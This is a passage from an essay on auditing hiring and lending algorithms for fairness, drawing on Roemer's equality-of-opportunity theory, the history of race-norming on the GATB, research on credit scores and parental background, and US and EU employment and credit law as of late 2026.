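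Barach explains that the remaining gap comes through the merit features, which differ between men and women. If the score is a weighted sum, the gap between the average scores of an advantaged type A and a disadvantaged type D has two parts:

$$\bar s_A-\bar s_D=\sum_{j\in P}w_j\,(\bar x_j^A-\bar x_j^D)+\sum_{i\in M}w_i\,(\bar x_i^A-\bar x_i^D)$$

P is the set of protected attributes and their signals, M is everything else on the résumé, and each w is the weight the model gives a feature. A swap test measures only the sum over P. The auditor holds M fixed and so treats the sum over M as legitimate.

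Roemer disputes this. His measure attributes any gap between types to circumstances, including the whole second sum if A and D are types. For example, many women work shorter weekly hours to look after children. An auditor who holds hours fixed is treating women as responsible for the average difference. That may be defensible, but reports of swap tests rarely include an argument for it.

Yashwant and colleagues write that counterfactual fairness maps "almost directly" onto this kind of test, although counterfactual fairness would let hours change along with sex. Barach is more careful and says he measures only how the model uses the protected inputs, not causes in the world. A swap test is good evidence within that limit, and an employer whose model fails one has a problem under any theory of equal opportunity.

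### When the government ranked applicants within groups

In the 1980s, the United States government ranked job applicants much as Roemer later proposed. The US Employment Service supplied the General Aptitude Test Battery to state employment offices, which refer job seekers to employers. From 1981 the service converted scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. As Gottfredson reports in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a raw score of 300 for many skilled jobs became the 79th percentile for a Black applicant, the 62nd for a Hispanic applicant and the 38th for anyone else. The offices then referred people in order of percentile.

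According to Gottfredson, the service believed that wider use of the test would raise productivity, but feared that employers would avoid a test on which racial groups scored so differently. It wasn't following a theory of justice. The Justice Department threatened to sue, and in 1986 the two agreed to wait for a National Academy of Sciences committee to review the practice.

The committee's 1989 chapter on referrals, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, put the test's average validity at 0.30, with about 90% of jobs between 0.20 and 0.40. Validity here means the correlation between test scores and job performance, usually as supervisors rated it, after corrections for flaws in the data. A correlation of 0.30 means scores account for about 9% of the variation in performance. Someone at the 16th percentile on the test would have a 38% chance of being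 an above-average worker, compared with 62% for someone at the 84th.

The test also predicted less well for Black workers. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* covers 72 studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. Before corrections, the average correlation was 0.19 for nonminority workers and 0.12 for Black workers, and in a quarter of the studies it was 0.03 or less for Black workers. However, using one prediction formula for everyone was somewhat more likely to overestimate Black workers than to underestimate them, at least if the supervisors' ratings were fair.

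With a test this weak, the choice of referral rule matters far more to applicants than to employers. The committee considered an office that refers 20% of majority applicants. It would refer 4% of minority applicants using raw scores and 20% using percentiles within each group. Switching to within-group percentiles would lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 on less favorable assumptions. The committee thought such losses trivial for an employer choosing one applicant in three, but more serious for one with 10 or 20 candidates per opening.

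We can use the committee's figures to estimate what would happen if employers could observe performance directly. With a validity of 0.20, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations in scores implies a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations in performance. If 20% of majority applicants reached some level of performance, about 15% of minority applicants would reach it, or roughly 12% on the less favorable assumptions. By this standard, using raw scores leads to far too few referrals of minority applicants, and using percentiles within groups leads to somewhat too many.

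### The argument over carpenters

The committee illustrated its reasoning with a study of 136 working carpenters. Gottfredson later used the same data to simulate the effect of an adjustment. The table combines the study's results with those of the simulation.

| | White, good work | White, poor work | Black, good work | Black, poor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on raw scores | 60 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
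| Fail on raw scores | 11 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Pass after adjusting Black scores | 60 | 9 | 14 | 17 |

On raw scores, half of the good Black carpenters fail the test, compared with 15% of the good white ones. But among carpenters who pass, 38% of the Black ones do poor work, compared with 13% of the white ones. Computer scientists argued about this same conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value three decades later. The committee chose equal error rates. It concluded that the test's failings shouldn't fall hardest on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination", and recommended that adjustments continue.

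Gottfredson replies that the errors affect everyone with a low score, regardless of race, and the committee agreed. In her simulation, the adjustment passes 6 good Black carpenters who would otherwise have failed, but it also passes 12 who do poor work, and it does nothing for the 11 good white carpenters who fail. She adds that employers choose from the top of the list, so the adjustment mainly helps minority applicants who already scored fairly well, not the low scorers whom the test had wrongly rejected. She also thinks the committee underestimated the test's validity, which would make the adjustments look more necessary than they were.

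Her point about race-neutral errors is strong. If the problem is the test's inaccuracy, the natural remedy is to rely on it less for everyone. Her simulation is weaker evidence because it includes only 45 Black carpenters and uses an arbitrary line between good and poor work.

Roemer's theory supplies a different defense of the practice. The committee also considered an adjustment that would equalize scores among people who perform equally well. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the test's validity, this adds

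$$(1-r^2)\,m$$

to each minority score. At a validity of 0.30, it removes 91% of the gap, so the results are almost the same as with percentiles. With a perfect test it would remove nothing. Roemer would still rank people within their types if the test were perfect, because his complaint concerns how people came to have their skills, not how accurately the test measures them.

But that defense needs a better list of circumstances than the Employment Service used. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article attacking the practice, objected that it treated "race alone" as the cause of the gap when the causes were poor education and limited opportunities. A white applicant from a failing school, for example, got no adjustment. The article concluded that the adjustments should be abandoned, but on Roemer's theory the objection is a reason to add circumstances to the list.

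The trial also exposed practical problems. The service calculated percentiles from people already in work, not from applicants. It used the same conversion tables nationwide, although the gap between groups varied widely from job to job. It didn't tell applicants that their percentiles came from different groups, which the committee called deceptive. Employers could also assume that equal percentiles meant equal expected performance. In the committee's illustration, an applicant at the median of their group had a 40% chance of being a better-than-average worker if they were Black and a 50% chance if they were white.

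As a compromise, the committee suggested referring everyone who qualified on either raw scores or percentiles. In its example, an employer with two openings asks for four candidates and receives six. Nobody loses a referral, although the white candidates face more competition.

Congress rejected all such schemes. Gottfredson recounts that the committee's idea of fairness appeared in the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became public, the sponsors of the next year's bill, already denying that it would create quotas, agreed to a ban. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, use different pass marks or otherwise alter results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

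### Employment law in December 2026

The rest of American employment law is less settled. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination on the same five grounds. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that employers may not give tests controlling force unless they are "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance". Under that ruling, a requirement that excludes Black applicants and has no demonstrated relation to the job is unlawful even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote this rule, known as the disparate impact doctrine, into Title VII in 1991.

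The doctrine only partly overlaps with Roemer's theory. An employer can defend an input by showing that it predicts performance, regardless of how the applicant acquired it. A degree from an expensive college might pass that test even if nearly all the variation in who has one came from parents' wealth.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. In guidance on hiring algorithms, archived in January 2025, the EEOC (2025) confirmed that the act covers all of an employer's selection procedures. According to the *Questions & Answers* on the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which the commission helped write, a procedure that disproportionately screens out a protected group is unlawful unless the employer has validated it or can otherwise justify it.

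The federal government has since turned against this approach. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", as part of an effort to limit disparate-impact enforcement. The title uses "equality of opportunity" in its formal sense, whereas Roemer contrasts his theory with meritocracy. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, are unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the interpretations had pressured employers to discriminate by race.

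Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that, in place of those rules, the office would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers could also presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job, which is generous given the validity figures from the 1980s.

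The opinion doesn't change Title VII. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, and state laws still apply, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But federal agencies are acting on the new view. In October 2026, the proposal to rescind the guidelines reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The same month, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. In July, it had also voted to propose that employers stop reporting workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. If that proposal succeeds, outside auditors may have even less data about types.

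New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must report each group's selection rate and the ratios between those rates. This is closer to Roemer's approach than a swap test is, because selection rates reflect the effects of schooling, experience and the rest of the résumé. As with the lender's approval rates, a difference between groups can show that a tool is unfair, but similar rates are only weak evidence that it is fair.

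The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight, but these requirements do not specify which parts of a résumé an auditor should count as effort.

### Ranks in a decision and ranks in an audit

The 1991 ban applies to employers who change people's results. An auditor can calculate ranks from a sample of past applicants and report whether people at the same rank had the same chance of an interview, without changing anyone's result. The employer can then respond by altering the model for everyone.

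Two court cases suggest how far an employer may go. Nassau County, New York, redesigned its police entrance exam to reduce its adverse effect on minority candidates, and in 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by white and Latino officers. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' exam after seeing who had passed. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. An employer therefore takes less legal risk if it audits a model and changes it before the next round of hiring than if it discards a shortlist.

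Changes that apply to everyone, however, may not achieve much. The National Academies' committee examined a rule that ignores race, under which offices would choose at random among applicants above a minimum score. This rule lost far more predictive power than adjusting scores did, and it brought in far fewer minority applicants. The committee also looked at an Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents. The exam's designers chose questions with the smallest racial gaps where they could, but after three years the overall gap had shrunk only modestly. An audit by rank can thus reveal a racial inequality that cannot legally be remedied in full.

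The ban doesn't mention parental income or school quality. An employer could apparently rank applicants among people from similar schools, as some universities do, without violating it. But if the employer did this to change the racial mix of its staff, it might face a claim that it was using schools as a stand-in for race. It would also need the data, which would again require the form about Dana's childhood.

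### Surgeons, basketball players and office staff

Roemer wouldn't always recommend ranking, even where it is legal. He asks why people laugh at the idea of equal opportunity for short players in professional basketball, when nobody chooses to be short. He answers that the sport has few players but millions of fans, whose enjoyment matters more than fairness to the players. But he would give short students a fair chance on high school teams, because some may become successful coaches.

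In general, Roemer holds that fairness to applicants matters less the closer a position is to the people who use its services, so he wants surgeons' final exams to test merit alone. An apprenticeship resembles a school place, and an anesthetist's post resembles a surgeon's. The job Dana wants probably falls between these two, since a slow administrator annoys customers but rarely endangers them. Roemer gives no formula for jobs like hers, so the auditor should ask the employer who would suffer from a bad hire, and how badly.

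An employer that invokes the interests of patients or customers must also show, with validity figures, how well its own model identifies bad hires. Roemer's limit gives them a claim to competent service, but they gain little from a strict cutoff on a test that accounts for 9% of the variation in performance. If the model's validity is low, the employer could give more weight to fairness between applicants without much harm to customers.

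### What a private firm owes

Roemer designed his theory for governments, which can fund schools, tax incomes and plan for a whole population. A firm meets Dana when she is already an adult, and it didn't run her school or set her parents' wages. If it alone accepts less productive applicants for the sake of fairness, its competitors may take its customers. It also has a fixed number of vacancies, so choosing Dana leaves someone else without the job. These are good reasons not to expect one employer to make up for all the disadvantages of Dana's childhood.

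Some of these arguments are weaker if the duty applies to every firm. A law that binds all employers removes most of the competitive disadvantage, at least within one country. A public agency can also take on part of the duty, as the Employment Service did when it chose whom to refer and left the hiring to employers. The state could pay firms to train people whose schools failed them, but Roemer thinks earlier spending is usually better. Writing about Stuyvesant, he argues that improving the elementary schools would do more than lowering the entry standard, and he suggests "no short-cuts" as a slogan.

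Firms have less excuse for failing to correct circumstances they created themselves. A company that gives extra points to its former unpaid interns is rewarding applicants whose parents could support them. A bank that gives women smaller portfolios and then promotes on portfolio size has produced the difference it measures. In such cases the employer holds the records and can correct the inequality it caused for everyone, by paying interns or sharing out assignments differently. An auditor can reasonably hold the firm to Roemer's full standard on these inputs. For Dana's missing degree, it may be fairer to report how much the model penalizes her background and let legislators decide who should pay to correct it.

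## Auditing a lending model

A lender knows much more than an employer about how applicants have behaved, but just as little about how they grew up. When Dana applied for her loan, the lender could look up her income, her debts and several years of payments, including any unpaid phone bill, but it had nothing on file about her parents.

Most of the usual inputs mix circumstance with effort. Dana's income reflects her schooling, her town's employers and her own decisions. The debt ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) rises when someone borrows for a holiday, but also when their employer cuts their hours or their parents can't help with college fees. Savings reflect thrift, but also gifts, inheritances and years of living rent-free at home.

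The length of a credit file depends largely on age, but parents can start a child's file early by adding the child to a credit card as an "authorized user". *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) found that Black and Hispanic children are half as likely as White children to have such an account. A lender could ignore these accounts and still consider everything the applicant did.

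The case for using an applicant's neighborhood is weaker still. Benjamin Keys, Neale Mahoney and Hanbin Yang studied adults who moved and found that where adults live has little effect on whether they fall behind on bills. A current postal code therefore seems to predict repayment mainly because of who lives there. American credit scores already leave out address, along with race, income and age.

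### Whether a late payment is a choice

Repayment history is the hardest input to classify. Paying a bill on time looks like the kind of conduct society holds people responsible for, but it also depends on having the money and perhaps on what people learned at home.

The best evidence on this comes from a study by Bakker and colleagues, first released in 2025. They linked credit-bureau records to census answers and tax returns for more than 25 million Americans. Their main sample links people born between 1978 and 1985 to their parents and includes a snapshot of each person's credit file every four years from 2004 to 2020. The credit score they used runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years.

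| Group | Average credit score in 2020 | At least 90 days late on a bill in the four years to age 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 740 | 20% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 630 | 62% |

No single circumstance accounts for these differences. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income have about the same average score as White people whose parents were at the 25th. Among White people from 25th-percentile families, those who grew up in Brooklyn average 719 and those who grew up in Indianapolis average 629. An auditor who recorded race and parental income but not hometown would attribute that 90-point difference to effort.

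Credit problems often start with small debts. More than 36% of Black 30-year-olds had overdue non-medical bills in collection, mostly for phone, television, electricity or gas, while 15% were behind on credit cards. Early problems also last. Between people's late twenties and late thirties, the gap in average credit score between the second and fourth fifths shrank only from 134 points to 122.

The obvious explanation is that some groups have less money, but income accounts for surprisingly little of the gap. Moving up one percentile in income reduces the chance of a serious late payment by about 0.35 percentage points. White people in the sample ranked about 16 percentiles above Black people, and the gap in late payments was 37 points. Income therefore explains about

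$$0.35\times 16\approx 5.6\ \text{points, or } 15\%\ \text{of the gap}$$

Bakker and colleagues then controlled for people's full five-year income history, which raised the share to 19%. They could also control for wealth for about 7,200 people. In that group, income and wealth together explained 33% of the racial gap, 45% of the gap by parental income and 11% of the variation between hometowns. Even among people who earned more than $300,000 every year from 2004 to 2008, the racial gap was still 37 points. Bakker and colleagues regard the shares as upper limits, because people with more money probably have other advantages that help them repay.

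Bad luck doesn't seem to fully explain the gaps either. In a survey of 754 adults aged 22 to 30, unexpected costs such as car repairs and legal bills explained less than 24% of them.

The evidence on childhood makes it much harder for a lender to argue that most of the remainder is conduct it may penalize. Parents' credit scores alone explain 37% of the racial gap and 47% of the gap by parental income, more than the applicant's own income does. To find out whether places cause differences in repayment, Bakker and colleagues studied children whose families moved once between counties. Each extra year that a child spent in a county with a repayment rate one percentage point higher raised the child's own rate in adulthood by about 0.02 points. The timing of a move made no difference before birth or after about age 25. When a family moved to a county where more people repay, younger siblings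 also benefited more than older ones.

An effect of 0.02 points a year adds up to about half a point over 25 years, so childhood exposure accounts for roughly half of the difference between hometowns. Adult income explains only about a tenth of this effect. Hendren, one of the study's economists, says in the Minneapolis Fed's *Why Do Some People Pay Loans on Time?* that the differences "have their roots in childhood". The evidence is strongest for hometowns and only suggestive for race and class.

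If the effect builds up evenly until 25, about 64% of it comes before 16, and Roemer would treat everything before that age as circumstance. Nobody knows exactly what children pick up. Standard tests of financial knowledge don't explain the gaps. Bakker and colleagues suspect that children absorb local habits, because those who move tend to take on the kinds of debt common in the new place, such as the large car loans that people in north Texas often fall behind on. If that's right, a late payer resembles Cohen's pupil who learned to dislike education. Dworkin would hold the late payer responsible for the habit unless they wished they didn't have it, while Cohen would ask how they acquired it.

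Roemer ranks people within their type, the group of people who share their circumstances. Suppose parental income is the only circumstance. Of people whose parents were in the bottom fifth, 62% had a serious late payment, so they occupy the bottom 62% of ranks and their average rank is the 31st percentile. Of people whose parents were in the top fifth, 20% had one, and their average rank is the 10th percentile. A serious late payment therefore counts more heavily against a surgeon's daughter than against Dana, whose parents were in the bottom fifth. People with clean records rank at the 81st percentile on average in Dana's type and at the 60th in the surgeon's daughter's.

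### Thin files and wrong scores

Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores, on average, understate the risk of lending to disadvantaged people, which makes ranking people this way less attractive to lenders. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind in the next four years. The figures were 54% for people with parents in the bottom fifth and 43% for those with parents in the top fifth.

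An auditor who insisted on equal predictive value would therefore have to ask for lower scores for Black borrowers. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the predictive information in race would widen the gap between Black and White scores from 100 points to about 130. Roemer's rule calls for higher scores for Black borrowers instead, because it treats the whole gap as circumstance, however well the score predicts repayment.

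A score can also be accurate on average for a group but badly wrong for individual members. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that scores are noisier for people with thin files (few accounts or a short history). These scores lump minority borrowers with solid repayment records together with riskier people.

Suppose half of applicants are reliable and repay 95% of the time, and the other half repay 65% of the time. A full file always shows which kind of applicant someone is, but a thin file is right only 70% of the time. The lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. With full files, it approves every reliable applicant. With thin files, the applicants who look reliable repay at a rate of

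$$0.7\times 95\%+0.3\times 65\%=86\%$$

so the lender rejects them all. The 86% is accurate, and an audit of the score's average errors would find nothing wrong, but every reliable applicant with a thin file has lost a loan. An auditor who ranked people by this score within their type would also put many of them in the wrong order.

Blattner and Nelson, unlike Bakker and colleagues, did not find that scores treated any group too generously on average, but they studied mortgage applicants, who have better credit than the general population. Thin files probably matter most for the young. At age 25, Black people are on average 23% more likely to fall seriously behind on payments than White people with the same score. This gap shrinks by age 30 as files fill up. By then, 91% of Americans have a credit file, with similar rates across groups, and Black people have about 10 accounts, compared with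 about 11 for White people.

More data would help reliable borrowers with thin credit files, but it might not help their group as a whole. Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that adding account information for mortgage applicants would widen the racial gap in scores.

### Approval, affordable credit or solvency

The rank rule would be hard to apply to loans even if the score were perfect. If an employer hires Dana because of her rank and she struggles, the employer and its customers bear much of the harm. If a lender approves her and she can't repay, she ends up with less money and a worse credit record. The auditor therefore has to decide what people should have an equal opportunity to get. It could be the loan they asked for, credit they can afford, or solvency, which here means not falling 90 days behind on any bill.

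Suppose two applicants each ask for 10,000 dollars. Both are at the median income for their type, which is 50,000 dollars for the advantaged applicant and 30,000 for the disadvantaged one. The advantaged applicant gets the loan and has a 6% chance of falling behind. The lender has three options for the disadvantaged applicant, with these invented results:

| | Full loan | Half the loan | No loan |
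|---|---|---|---|
| Falls behind on a bill | 30% | 12% | 8% |
| Gets the loan requested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gets some credit and keeps up with bills | 70% | 88% | 0% |
| Keeps up with bills | 70% | 88% | 92% |

On all three objectives, the disadvantaged applicant never does better than the advantaged one, so under Roemer's rule the lender chooses whatever is best for the disadvantaged applicant. If the objective is approval, the best choice is the full loan, and the lender should look at the applicant's income rank instead of their income. If the objective is affordable credit, the best choice is half the loan, and the lender may use actual income to set the amount but not to reject people. If the objective is solvency, the lender should refuse the loan, and low income becomes a good reason for rejection.

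Approval is the easiest objective to audit, but it ignores what happens to borrowers afterwards. Solvency takes that into account, but a lender could do well on it by turning away every poor applicant. It also depends on the 8% figure for what would happen without the loan. If Dana needs the money to repair the car she drives to work, refusing her might raise that figure to 20%, and half the loan would then be best for her solvency too.

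Affordable credit seems the best choice for most consumer loans, but it needs a limit, because a loan of 100 dollars would be safer still and would do nobody much good. The auditor must also consider the price. Suppose a lender recovers nothing from people who fall behind and charges just enough interest to cover its losses on a one-year loan. With a default rate of p, the interest rate is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}-1$$

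The interest rate comes to 6% for the advantaged applicant. For the disadvantaged applicant, it is 14% on the half loan and 43% on the full loan. The higher rate would itself cause more defaults. A lender could approve both applicants in full, report equal approval rates and still offer one of them a loan that few people on 30,000 dollars could afford.

### What rejected women would have to change

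Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, look at what happens after a rejection. Theirs is a recourse measure, in which effort means the least costly set of changes that would win approval:

$$c^*(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_W\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

Here x is the applicant's record, δ is the set of changes, h is the model's score, τ is the cutoff, and W weights each feature by how hard it is to change. Total difficulty is a weighted straight-line distance. A second, causal version counts only the changes people make directly, not the knock-on effects.

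Dana is 3 points short of the cutoff. Suppose a year of schooling and 1,000 dollars of income each take one unit of effort. If schooling does not affect income, her easiest route is 1.5 more years and 1,500 more dollars, for a total effort of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. In the causal version, each year of schooling also raises her income by 2,000 dollars, so she needs only 0.9 more years and 300 dollars beyond that, for a total effort of about 0.95.

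Fang and colleagues joined two sets of American mortgage records. One includes borrowers' sex but not whether they repaid, and the other includes repayment but not sex. They matched loans on location, occupancy, purpose, size and interest rate, keeping only unique matches. This left 9,195 loans from 2018, 3,794 to women and 5,401 to men. About 6.9% of the women and 6.8% of the men later fell at least 90 days behind on payments, and their average credit scores were 743 and 744. The women reported lower incomes and took smaller loans.

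The researchers trained a model to predict default, then trained others that also met standard fairness measures: equal approval rates, equal error rates or equal precision among approved applicants. Under all of them, rejected women were further from approval than rejected men, but the size of the difference varied a lot. On one scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), it averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093.

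They then trained the model with a penalty on gaps in average effort. The table compares the ordinary model with models trained under the strongest penalty they tried on separate features and the weakest they tried on causal effort.

| | No penalty | Separate features | Causal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the effort gap | 0% | 60% | 91% |
| Correct predictions | 71.9% | 70.6% | 70.1% |
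| Chance of scoring a repayer above a defaulter | 72.4% | 72.2% | 66.9% |
| Interest per approved loan | $9,972 | $9,401 | $9,698 |
| Expected loss per approved loan | $7,251 | $7,131 | $8,770 |
| Risk-adjusted return | 11.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% |

Risk-adjusted return is interest minus expected loss, divided by a measure of how much worse losses could get. The first method costs the lender little. The second cut the lender's return by about two-thirds, and accuracy fell to 63.0% with the strongest causal penalty. Fang and colleagues point out that the return stayed positive, but that would reassure few lenders. With another kind of model, the causal penalty reduced the gap by only 60 to 70% but had little effect on returns, so the reduction in the gap and the loss of return both depend on the model.

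The fall in the average gap also overstates how similar women's and men's prospects became. With a slightly stronger causal penalty, the average gap fell by 96%, but one measure of the difference between their full distributions rose from 0.31 to 0.47, though this varied widely between runs.

Another version compares each rejected applicant with a counterfactual twin of the other sex. It reduced the difference between twins by more than 99% and left the return at 11.5%. In a model like this, twins need equal effort only if they get the same score, so this version amounts to counterfactual fairness for rejected applicants.

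Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so a "rejected" woman is one the model would have turned down. Approving everybody would have been correct about 93% of the time, because real lenders had already screened out the riskiest applicants. The results are therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a description of women whom lenders refuse.

### Why this isn't Roemer's effort

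Like other recourse measures, this one covers only what people still have to do, not what they have already done. In the model that Fang and colleagues used, it comes to something quite simple:

$$\text{effort}=\frac{\text{points short of the cutoff}}{\text{a constant}}$$

The constant depends on the model and the assumed costs, and it's the same for every applicant. The formula holds as long as everyone can make the changes it calls for. If the auditor decides that raising income is twice as hard as first assumed, everyone's effort changes in the same proportion. The effort gap between women and men is therefore the gap in their average shortfall in different units, and it contains no information about how hard anyone tried.

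An example from Fang and colleagues shows how loosely their measure of effort fits the ordinary idea of effort. A rejected applicant earns $92,000 and has a credit score of 662. They offer five plans for getting approved, based on different assumptions about what is hard to change. The extra income required ranges from about $7,000 to $99,000, yet the measured effort is about 0.16 in every plan. Each plan also involves finding a co-borrower, which is easy for someone whose father will sign but may be impossible for someone like Dana.

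The costs could reflect such differences, since Fang and colleagues let lenders or applicants set them individually. But their group comparison uses one set of costs for everyone and includes sex as the only circumstance. They also say that an effort gap isn't by itself evidence of unfair treatment, because one group may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment. The measure is worthwhile when used as they suggest, to prompt a search for a model with a smaller gap and similar losses. An auditor should call it the distance to approval, so that nobody mistakes it for a measure of responsibility.

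### Comparing applicants with similar finances

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, audit models without using effort or causal equations. They match each applicant with the most similar real applicant from another group and estimate how much each feature contributed to the two scores. A model might approve both people but rely on credit score and income for one, and on employment history and collateral for the other. Popoola and Sheppard call this difference hidden procedural bias. They found it in models that met the usual fairness measures, on data that included mortgage applications. Penalizing it during training reduced it substantially.

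Auditors make most of the moral judgments when they choose which features to match on. A feature qualifies if it reflects the ability to repay, is legally permitted and isn't a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Typical features are income, credit score, length of credit history, debt ratio, length of employment and liquid savings. Popoola and Sheppard usually leave out home address, the applicant's college and some occupations. The method therefore treats five of the six inputs at the start of this section as legitimate, counting repayment history as part of the credit score, and rejects only neighborhood.

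This method is useful against a lender that penalizes people for where they live. Matched applicants have similar finances but may have very different addresses, so any weight the model puts on address appears as a difference in how it treats them. But the method gives no grounds for objecting to Dana's rejection. Her match in the favored group would also earn about 34,000 dollars, not the 38,000 dollars Dana might have earned in different circumstances, so the model would treat both alike.

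The credit score's place on the list is also questionable, because the median score is 743 for White Americans and 604 for Black Americans, which makes it at least a partial proxy for race. Popoola and Sheppard also match people only with others who had the same recorded outcome, such as repaying, so that differences in risk don't distort the comparison. If upbringing affects repayment as much as Bakker and colleagues' results suggest, matching on the outcome removes some of the influence that Roemer wants to measure. Popoola and Sheppard don't claim that their matches are causal counterfactuals. A lender that passes their test has shown consistency, which is closer to formal equality of opportunity than to Roemer's.

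### Credit law in December 2026

American law has moved toward that formal standard. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which used to let borrowers bring disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, effectively eliminates disparate impact as a ground for liability under the act, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Fang and colleagues suggest that borrowers could use the disparate-impact test to challenge unequal routes to approval, but the new rule removes that option.

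The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts "special purpose credit programs", which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. Commercial lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programs. Setting separate cutoffs by race, as the rank rule might recommend, would still violate the act because it treats applicants differently based on a protected attribute.

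Courts may still overturn the changes. One lawsuit is pending in the District of Columbia (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

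The doctrine still applies to lenders under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. New Jersey has adopted a new disparate-impact rule. Mortgage lenders have sued to block it, arguing that it pushes them toward race-conscious decisions, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. If Dana's loan isn't for housing, her protection against neutral rules that have a disparate impact may depend on which state she lives in.

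The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under its original timetable, the high-risk duties applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender needs to check which date applies.

### Auditing without data on race

Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, for which lenders must collect and report some of this information, which is why researchers so often study mortgages. A CFPB rule will extend data collection to small-business loans starting January 1, 2028. For a personal loan like Dana's, the auditor usually has to infer race from surnames, addresses or both.

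Inferring people's race inaccurately can hide the problem an auditor is looking for. In 2022 the company behind VantageScore, the score Bakker and colleagues used, reported that the score predicted late payments equally well for every racial group. The company had used the racial make-up of people's ZIP codes in place of their own race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the result, then repeated the test with the race people had reported to the census and found the difference of 14 points at a score of 650.

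Part of that difference could disappear when borrowers are grouped by ZIP code. Suppose one ZIP code is 70% Black and another is 10% Black, and everyone else in both is White. If, among borrowers with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers fall behind in each place, the overall rates for the two ZIP codes are 56.8% and 48.4%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to about 8 because each area contains both groups. It could vanish if people who live in mixed areas also differ in other ways.

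An auditor could avoid guessing by having a public agency link the lender's records to census answers and return only group totals, much as Bakker and colleagues did with the credit bureau's records. A single lender may struggle to get an agency to cooperate, though. Parental income and hometown are easier to collect, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't list either as a protected attribute. The auditor could ask a sample of applicants about both, then compare their credit scores with the county figures Bakker and colleagues published by race, parental income and hometown. Those figures would show whether Dana's score is high or low for someone who grew up as she did, which a lender can't learn from its own files.
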